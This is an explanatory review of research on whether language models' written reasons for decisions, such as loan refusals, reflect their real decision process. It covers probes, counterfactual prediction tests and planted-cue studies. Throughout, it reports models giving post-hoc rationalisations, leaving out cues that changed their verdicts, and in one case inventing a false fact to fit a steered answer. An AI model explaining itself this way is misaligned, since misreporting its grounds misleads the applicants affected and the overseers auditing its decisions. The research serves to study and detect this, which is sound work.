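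The method's developers deleted individual claims to test what each contributed. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score did favour truth to some extent. But deleting a false claim related to the input text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that related false claims were helping the reconstruction. Both trends were noisy, and the rate of invented claims stayed flat during training. The developers tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing, which are closer to a rationale's claim about why a model refused a loan.

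*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found a similarly weak association between another indicator, a concept-alignment score for chains of thought, and a measured causal effect. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, 52 to 56 per cent of chains with above-median alignment also had an above-median effect on three datasets, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. For another model, on mathematics problems, the figure was 47 per cent.

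### When outsiders give the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that compared people's reports of what influenced their judgments with the actual influences and with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a job application and rated the applicant on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, predicted how each detail would affect such a rating.

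| Rating | Correlation of reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The observers' guesses were close to the reports on every rating, but the reports were accurate only for intelligence. Agreement was also highest for intelligence, so it was some evidence of accuracy, but anyone who took a correlation of 0.89 to mean that the reports were accurate would have been badly wrong about liking. The observers predicted the reasons, whereas in a cold reconstruction they would have had to recover the verdicts from the reasons. Each correlation is also based on averages for only five details.

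Critics have challenged Nisbett and Wilson's interpretation of such results. Šekrst and Geld note a 1978 objection that effects measured across a group can't establish what any one person could or couldn't report. Another reanalysis of the job-application data concluded that participants did have access to their own processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of access. A participant who remembers exactly what influenced them and an observer with a good theory of such influences could give the same answer. This is also a reason for caution about cold reconstruction, because agreement with an outsider can't show whether a report is true or false.

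Recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options with several attributes and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the stated weights and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also identified their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. The researchers could establish this because they compared the reports with patterns in the choices themselves, rather than relying on an outsider's opinion of the reports.

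Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. When stockbrokers say how they weigh a company's earnings, Nisbett and Wilson suggest also asking them how other stockbrokers weigh earnings. If that answer predicts a broker's own behaviour just as well, the self-report is not evidence of self-knowledge.

A lender could make the same kind of comparison with a second model that writes rationales from only the applications and verdicts. The share of its rationales from which judges recover the verdict estimates the pass rate for rationalised ones. If that share is 90 per cent, then even if every faithful rationale passed, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11, and a pass could raise a 50 per cent chance of faithfulness to at most 52.6 per cent.

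The ratio is large only if rationalised rationales usually fail. This requires a test on which a false reason leads the judge to the wrong answer, such as predicting what the model would decide if the applicant had a ten-year credit history. To measure the pass rates of faithful and rationalised rationales, the experimenter also needs models whose real reasons are already known. Training models to do well on a measure may raise the pass rate of rationalised text. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns that people could misuse its methods to make explanations appear more reliable than they are.

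### Reasons written before the verdict

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but this order doesn't show when the model reached its decision. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps constructed to rationalise a predetermined answer, and a model can write such steps before it states the answer.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether models' answers were already set before the reasoning began. They gave four kinds of two-way question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the eventual answer from the model's internal activations at the last point before the reasoning. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly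 chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On three of the four tasks, the AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 15 model-task combinations.

An answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it, so Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than pushes of the same size in random directions. The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly changed that answer directly rather than by changing an earlier commitment. The models were also small. In one model trained specifically to reason, the probe had some success, but the pushes rarely changed the answer.

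These results show that a model can decide before it writes its rationale, even when the rationale appears before the verdict in the output. They don't show that every model does this. But even if the postcode model had not settled on a verdict when it began writing, the postcode could still have led it to mention the credit history.

### Later words that depend on earlier ones

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. The rationale is therefore part of the input when the model produces its verdict, but this does not guarantee that the model relies on the reasons it gave.

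Giving a model its own rationale before it decides guarantees only that the model could use it. The model can still decide from the application alone. When Cox and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The effects were often larger when they inserted reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, this changed more than half the answers for every model. The models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but misleading reasoning could still change them.

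Reliance therefore has to be measured for each model and task, and finding it does not show that a rationale is faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that reliance and faithfulness follow different patterns. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought when their initial beliefs were strong, while unfaithfulness on its own was more common when those beliefs were weak.

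### Recovering a surprising verdict

Matching an obvious verdict proves little, but unexpected verdicts are much harder to match by luck. Suppose the lender's model refuses a group of strong applicants, and judges who see only the applications predict 2 per cent of these refusals. With the rationales, they predict more than 90 per cent. Even this improvement does not show that the rationales reveal how the model made the decisions.

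If judges recover 95 per cent of the refusals from faithful rationales and 90 per cent from rationalised ones, either kind of rationale makes a match at least 45 times as likely as the application alone does, so the rationales certainly give the judges information. But a match is still only 1.06 times as likely with a faithful rationale as with a rationalised one. A model that is rationalising has access to its own verdict, however surprising that verdict is to other people, and can convey it just as well.

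Surprising verdicts might be harder to rationalise, since a strong application contains few grounds for refusal, and the likelihood ratio would then be larger. But a model can invent facts to support its verdict. In one of the tests by Cox and colleagues, a model first gave the right answer to a question about a sentence involving the footballer Lionel Messi. When they pushed its activations towards the other answer, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and changed its answer to match. A judge who saw only that reasoning could easily recover the new answer. In other cases the model listed true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and a judge might well fail to recover those answers.

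Checking the stated facts would catch the false claim about Messi, but it wouldn't show whether a true remark about fourteen months of credit history was the actual reason for the refusal. A surprising refusal may be a reason to look for a hidden cause, because an applicant who seems sound on every accepted criterion may have lost the loan on one the lender doesn't accept.

### Tasks that need written steps

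Some tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results. If a model can't add up three years of bank statements in one go, but gets the right total when it writes out monthly subtotals, the subtotals very probably helped, because it couldn't have composed them to fit a total it didn't yet have. This is good evidence that the written text helped cause the answer, and the two-model argument doesn't undermine it.

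The results from Cox and colleagues are consistent with this. Written reasoning generally helped most on their fourth task, which asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 78.4 to 88.6 per cent. The probes were also much worse at predicting the answer in advance on that task, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88, which suggests that the models often worked out the answer as they wrote.

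The need for written steps has to be shown for each model. On the same task, Gemma 2 2B scored 62.2 per cent with reasoning and 62.4 per cent without. A large benefit also does not mean that every answer depended on the text. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing, but its eventual answers were also the easiest on this task to predict beforehand. A judge who recovers the total from the subtotals has shown only that the subtotals are readable. Evidence that the model relied on the steps comes from comparing its performance with and without them.

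Written steps that a model needs can also be inaccurate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes cases in which the final answer is correct even though the written steps contain errors, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text. Many verdicts don't require long calculations, so a model can, for example, refuse an applicant because of a postcode without writing anything down.

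A single decision can involve both kinds of work. The lender's model may need its written subtotals to calculate that existing repayments take up 61 per cent of an applicant's income. It could then treat 61 per cent as too high only in the twelve postcodes.

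## Predicting the model's verdicts on altered cases

Suppose a reader knows that the lender's model refused the applicant with fourteen months of credit history. The experimenter asks what the model would decide if the applicant had ten years of history and the same address. If the reader trusts the rationale, they will predict approval. But the model refuses again because of the postcode, so the false rationale has led to a wrong prediction.

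*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well a reader can use a rationale to predict the verdicts of the model that wrote it on altered cases. Predicting these verdicts is harder than recovering the original one, because the reader must infer a rule from one decision and apply it to a case that the rationale doesn't discuss. A false reason can therefore lead the reader to a wrong prediction, which seldom happens in a cold reconstruction.

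### From one answer to a rule

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to free-text explanations from language models. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was factually correct but misrepresented how GPT-4 answers such questions.

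Their procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to settle.
3. People decide whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to each new question. If not, the new question drops out.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the experimenters compare its answers with the ones people inferred.

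This produces two scores:

precision = matching answers / new questions for which people could infer an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

"We refuse anyone with less than two years of credit history" has high generality because it implies a verdict on many different applications, but its precision is high only if the model does refuse those people.

On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, people could infer an answer to between 53 and 59 per cent of the new questions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Precision on those questions was about 80 per cent. Explanations written before the answer did not do substantially better than those written after it. Precision also did not correlate with how correct and coherent people found the explanations, so a lender couldn't substitute its customers' approval for this test.

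The 80 per cent is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues didn't test readers without explanations, and a reader may be able to predict many yes-or-no answers from knowledge of the subject alone. They did check that the test can detect bad explanations. When they made a model defend the answer it had rejected, on questions it normally got right, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. But those explanations argued for the wrong verdict. The lender's rationale is harder to detect because it argues for the verdict the model actually gave and is wrong only about the grounds.

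A true explanation can also lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose a model says that omnivores can use chopsticks, but doesn't class pigs as omnivores. It then says that pigs can't use chopsticks, which is consistent with its explanation. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores predicts that it will say they can. Chen and colleagues told readers to use their own knowledge for anything the explanation left out, so the mismatch would count against the explanation.

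### How much the explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues added the missing arm, in which the judge predicts the altered verdict without the explanation. They report the improvement as a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a judge correctly predicts the model's verdicts on 70 of 100 altered cases without the rationales and 80 with them, the gain is 10 percentage points and the normalised gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.33. This is a net reduction of one third in the judge's errors. A negative score means that the judge made more errors with the rationales than without them.

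The cases came from seven public datasets, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered cases from each. In six of them, the model read a short profile and answered a question with two possible verdicts, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The altered case was another profile from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. The seventh dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. Eighteen models gave verdicts and explanations, and five models served as judges.

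Explanations from all 18 models helped, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table shows both extremes and three of the larger models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 points | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 points | 36.5% |
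| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 points | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 points | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 points | 28.4% |

The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. Across all models, it was 42.8 per cent on diabetes cases but only 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas, so judges predicted the model's choices better without its explanations.

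Part of the gain came from judges less often predicting a change that didn't happen. Without explanations, they expected the verdict to change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases in which it stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to between 12 and 20 per cent. An explanation may reduce these errors by revealing the model's rule, but a confident defence of the original verdict might also reduce them by persuading judges that the verdict would hold. Comparing the results with a judge who always predicts "no change" would help to show how much the explanations add beyond making judges expect the same verdict.

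The two stronger judges also gained less, improving by about 5 points compared with 11 to 12 for the three weaker ones. The difference remains after normalising, with gains of about 23 to 24 per cent for the stronger judges and 33 to 36 per cent for the weaker ones.

No explanation could have produced perfect predictions, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues used repeated answers to estimate the highest possible normalised gain, which was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved only about 35 per cent, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

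### When every judge is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five judges predict the altered verdict wrongly after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, including 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The term is a little strong, because some of the judges may also have been wrong before reading the explanation.

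In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

A cold reconstruction would have found nothing wrong with GPT-5.2's explanation, because anyone told that the model avoids active measures can work out that the car continued straight. The model's answer to the altered case shows that the stated principle can't explain both choices. A preference for saving women would explain both, but one pair of answers can't establish that, especially since each model answered each question only once.

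In the income dataset, changing a person's education raised the rate of highly misleading explanations, while changing their race, sex or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task. A rationale for a lending decision may therefore be inaccurate even when it cites legitimate financial criteria.

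### Comparing a model's explanation with an outsider's

Mayne and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people. They replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same verdict on the same case. The table gives the normalised gain for the three largest models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Outsiders' explanations | Difference |
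|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Both explanations defend the same verdict on the same case, so if a model's own explanation helped only by sounding plausible or supplying background facts, a good explanation from another model should have helped as much. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the altered case, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models gave different verdicts. All five judges predicted each model's verdict correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other's.

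Even so, the outsiders' explanations produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the normalised gain. Judges could therefore have got most of the help from a model that played no part in the decision.

One possible source of the remaining advantage is that a model that reasons in writing before it answers can consult that text when it explains itself. This can't explain all of the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and still had an advantage, as did GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off.

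A model's general outlook may also affect its verdicts and its explanations separately. If a model treats short job tenure as a warning sign, this will influence its verdicts, and the model will also tend to mention tenure when justifying them. Its explanations would then predict its behaviour better than an outsider's explanations would, even if it made them up afterwards without any access to how it had reached the verdicts.

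The outsiders also had an easier task than a real investigator would, because each was explaining its own verdict rather than working out why another model had given the same one. An outsider who had studied several hundred of the model's past decisions might have written explanations as good as the model's own, or better. The experiment shows that explanations carry some information specific to the model, but not that the model observed its own decision process.

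### A test on unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported a much less favourable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They collected behaviour that no experimenter had planted, mostly from prompts in real user conversations. One model searched repeated responses to each prompt for unexpected behaviour. An investigating model then edited the prompt, ran it again and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

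For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a piece of code that picks random numbers as 2 to 9, when it was really 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two quantities, but the one called "max" was not the maximum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 contained the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was no more than 15. Judges read the original conversation, with or without the model's own explanation of its behaviour, and predicted whether each claim was true.

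Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of the five judges, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on the findings of tens of thousands of investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest judges but made the strongest ones less accurate. These explanations made confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and the claims were often wrong.

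Like self-explanations, three tools that read a model's internal activations failed to improve a judge's predictions in a related experiment on this kind of material. One described the activations in words, but its descriptions explicitly identified the relevant feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the claims whose edit had changed that behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for self-knowledge, by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would affect one model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after identical training. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Mayne and colleagues, because it concerns trained predictions rather than explanations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that any advantage models have in predicting themselves may be fragile, or may need more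 training data to appear on such varied tasks.

Qwen3-8B gave a reason for a choice that failed to predict what it chose when the case changed. The model had to choose two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although it was as popular as before.

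### Human readers and question-answering tasks

The studies above relied mainly on language models as judges, and people may benefit much less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* altered StrategyQA questions in seven ways, such as changing "all" to "some" or replacing a key word with a related one. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. Twenty-eight people took a smaller version of the test with GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

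The participants' notes suggest why their confidence exceeded their accuracy. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them away from a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Similarly, a lender that gave its customers rationales could make them more confident that they understand how the model works without making them much better at predicting its decisions.

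The judges' success is also a poor guide to how well people would do. On the questions that people answered, the language-model judge agreed with their yes-or-no predictions only about 60 per cent of the time.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the model answered a question about a passage, and the altered case was another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy in predicting the model's answers by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by about 3 to 4 points. But much of the benefit was not specific to the model that produced the reasoning. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of two other models.

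Some reasoning helped because it came close to answering the new question. In one example, the new question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. In its reasoning about the original question, the model had written that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Leakage can therefore return if the altered case is close enough to the original or draws on the same text, even when the judge is predicting a different verdict.

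Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking with the Qwen 3 models, where short explanations helped judges more than the full reasoning did. The reasoning was more than five times as long and didn't have to single out the details that mattered. A short list of the decisive facts may be easier to use when the case is a loan application, while longer reasoning may help with questions about a passage because it covers more of the passage.

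### Training for predictability

If explanations don't help readers predict a model's verdicts, developers could try training the model to write better explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let a judge predict the models' verdicts on two kinds of altered case.

In the first kind, the original prompt included a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and the altered prompt left it out. After the models were trained, the judge scored about 35 points higher at telling whether the cue had influenced the answer, on a measure that balances correct detections against false alarms. The models could still follow the cue as often as before, because the training rewarded them only for disclosing its influence accurately.

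In the second kind, a language model wrote a variety of related questions, and training raised the judge's accuracy by only about 2 points. Hase and Potts had chosen questions on which the judge and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the judge would find it harder to predict the model's answer just by solving the question.

The difference between 35 and 2 suggests that a model can learn to disclose one known influence without learning to describe its decision rule in general. Even disclosure improved only for cues that favored an answer, not for cues against one. A model that had learned to disclose the influence of postcodes might still fail to mention the influence of a surname.

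### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Altered cases | Gain from the model's own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Two-way verdicts, mostly on short profiles | Similar cases from the same data | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Unexpected behaviour in open conversations | Edits that an investigator thought might matter | None before training |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | General-knowledge questions | Seven kinds of altered question | About 30 points for a weaker judge, 15 for a stronger one and 2 for people |
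| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Questions about a passage | Another question about the same passage | 18 to 24 points for reasoning, 3 to 4 for later explanations |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A profile lists a few labelled details, so a useful explanation only has to identify which ones mattered. An open conversation has no such list, and the cause may be as obscure as a variable name in a piece of code. Choosing unexpected behaviour also favours cases where the obvious reason is wrong.

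The choice of model is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, because both included Qwen3-8B. Its explanations produced a normalised gain of 29.2 per cent in Mayne and colleagues' study and no gain in Karvonen and colleagues' study, though Karvonen and colleagues ran it with its reasoning turned off.

The baselines differed too. In the profile tasks, a judge without the explanation saw only a two-way verdict. In the conversations, the judge read the model's whole response, which might already contain clues to its behaviour. Strong judges predicted well from the response alone, so an explanation had less to add. But this can't be the only reason, because the untrained models' explanations didn't help the weak judges either.

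The choice of altered cases may be the most important difference between the two studies. Mayne and colleagues used close neighbours of the original case and found that, for Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain shrank as more details changed. Karvonen and colleagues tested edits that their investigator had thought worth trying, including those that turned out to make no difference. A plausible explanation helps little when the false claims are also plausible. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, their results can't show how much each difference contributed.

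For a lender, the favourable result is most relevant to ordinary applications that differ in a few recorded details. The unfavourable result is more relevant to investigating a strange refusal, when an accurate explanation would be most useful.

### Whether predictive value is faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. There are good reasons to define faithfulness this way. Anyone with access to the model can check such predictions, even though nobody can compare an explanation directly with the model's true reasons. Many users also need predictions; an applicant, for example, wants to know what would change the decision. Researchers already judge some other explanation methods by how well they approximate a model's behaviour near a given case.

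Chen and colleagues similarly treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which the reader must be human. They point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no person could use them to predict anything. Karvonen and colleagues avoid claims about internal computation and define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test. On this view, if a rationale correctly predicted the lender's decisions under every possible change to an application, including a change of postcode alone, there would be little reason to object to it.

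Real studies test only some of the possible changes, so a false reason can predict well if it goes together with the true one. Even if every faithful explanation helps with prediction, some unfaithful ones may help too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* acknowledges that an explanation can improve predictions while being persuasive or composed after the fact.

Suppose the lender's model refuses people only because of their postcodes, but its rationale cites a short credit history. An experimenter tests the rationale on 100 altered versions of the application. In the lender's data, short histories and the postcodes the model refuses usually occur together, so most of the alterations change both or neither.

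| Change to the application | Number | Reader predicts | Model decides | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different income | 45 | Refused | Refused | 45 |
| Longer history and different postcode | 45 | Approved | Approved | 45 |
| Longer history only | 5 | Approved | Refused | 0 |
| Different postcode only | 5 | Refused | Approved | 0 |

The reader is right 90 per cent of the time. If the same reader had scored 70 per cent without the rationale, the normalised gain would be (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.67, well above the best result for any of the 18 models. But the rationale is false, and it leads the reader to the wrong answer on all ten applications that separate the two factors.

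Altered cases taken from real records are realistic, but they can preserve the correlations that let a false reason predict the model's verdicts. A high gain on such cases is still better evidence of faithfulness than high agreement in a cold reconstruction, because at least some of the cases could have exposed the false reason. To rule out the postcode as the model's actual reason, the experimenter would have to suspect that it mattered and then change it while keeping the credit history fixed.

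## Changing the supposed cause and watching the verdict

The history model and the postcode model produced identical records, so no reader could tell them apart. An experimenter who can submit new applications can distinguish them with two edits. Both models refuse the applicant with fourteen months of credit history and an address in one of the twelve postcodes. If the experimenter changes only the address, the history model still refuses and the postcode model approves. If the experimenter restores the address and lengthens the credit history to ten years, the history model approves and the postcode model refuses. The experimenter compares each model's verdicts with its stated reasons, without having to predict anything from the rationale as readers did in the tests on altered cases.

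An experimenter can change three different things, and each change tests a different claim.

| What changes | Lending example | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the case that the rationale doesn't cite | A different postcode | The rationale leaves out nothing that decided the verdict |
| The ground that the rationale cites | Ten years of history instead of fourteen months | The cited ground made a difference to the verdict |
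| The text of the rationale | "Fourteen months is long enough" instead of "too short" | The model relied on what it had written |

Editing the application tests whether the rationale is faithful. If we edit the rationale instead, we test whether the model's verdict depends on that text, which can be true even when the rationale omits a postcode that also affected the verdict.

### Changing a feature that the rationale leaves out

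In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, the models' answers moved towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it. Later researchers have kept this design. They plant a cue, check whether it changes the verdict, and look for it in the rationale.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tried this on six models that choose the better of two texts. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added made-up labels about the texts' source or date, or about the authors' age, gender, ethnicity or education. One story might be dated 2025 and the other 1950. The model chose a text and briefly explained why. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the texts unchanged and asked again.

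The reported effect is the difference between two rates. If a model chooses the first story in 60 of 100 pairs when that story has the newer date, and in 44 when it has the older one, the shift is 16 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so at least 16 choices changed, and possibly more. The table gives the results for stories.

| Model | Shift towards "new" | Rationales that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" | Rationales that mention education |
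|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |

The mention rates cover all the rationales, including those for choices that the labels didn't affect, so a low rate alone doesn't prove that a model concealed anything. But in some rows the gap is too large for unaffected choices to explain. Qwen3-235B changed its choice in at least 74 pairs when the education labels were swapped. In each of those pairs, one of its two choices must differ from the one it would have made without labels. Only 26 of its 200 rationales mentioned education, so the rationales for at least 48 of those altered choices didn't mention it.

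Models mentioned the labels more often when they compared factual answers. On that task, Gemma 3 27B referred to the date in 46 per cent of its rationales and Qwen3-235B in 57 per cent, with shifts of 37 and 32 points. A model can therefore mention a cue on one task and omit it on another. All these models are well behind current ones, which may behave differently. *The Silent Judge*, a smaller study by three of the same researchers (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani), found the same preferences for newer texts and for human or expert authors in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which again almost never acknowledged the labels.

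Mentioning a feature doesn't show that it affected the verdict either. When Gemma 3 27B judged factual answers, 25 per cent of its rationales mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity, but its choices showed no net shift. Searching the lender's rationales for the word "postcode" would be just as unreliable without testing whether changing the postcode changes the verdicts.

### When a label has an effect but its meaning doesn't

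It can be hard to tell which part of an edit had the effect. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small models to compare pairs of summaries written by the same language model. The summaries were so similar that two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Tapwal and colleagues then labelled summary 1 as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of a traditional program, reversed the labels, or attached a credible but irrelevant badge. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each model preferred summary 1 under the ordinary prompt.

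| Model | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as a language model's | Labels reversed | Irrelevant badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly changed the choices. But a model that preferred summaries labelled as written by a language model should have moved to summary 2 after the reversal, and none did. Tapwal and colleagues call this negligible anchoring on the labels in one place and strong anchoring in another. A safer conclusion is that adding any labels pushed most of the models towards summary 1, for reasons the experiment doesn't identify.

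When the two summaries were identical, the models chose neither at least 976 times out of 1,000, whatever the labels. Tapwal and colleagues don't specify which prompt they used for this check, which matters because the ordinary prompt never produced a tie in the main experiment. If the result holds for that prompt, the labels may affect a choice only when the texts differ at least slightly.

The verdicts became much steadier when the models first wrote notes on each summary, with quotations, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without being able to edit them. In another test, the models judged under reversed labels and then saw the original ones. They changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts under the ordinary prompt, compared with 5 to 22 per cent when they had to use fixed notes. Much of the stability came from calling most pairs a tie, which was reasonable for these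 summaries but would not help a lender that has to approve or refuse. The study reports no confidence intervals. Tapwal and colleagues consider steadiness under irrelevant cues necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

### Omission or incompleteness

A rationale can't mention everything that influenced a verdict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers who plant hints often mistake an incomplete account for an unfaithful one. They tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a tag in the prompt's metadata that gave the answer, and black squares beside the suggested option. At least 80 per cent of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

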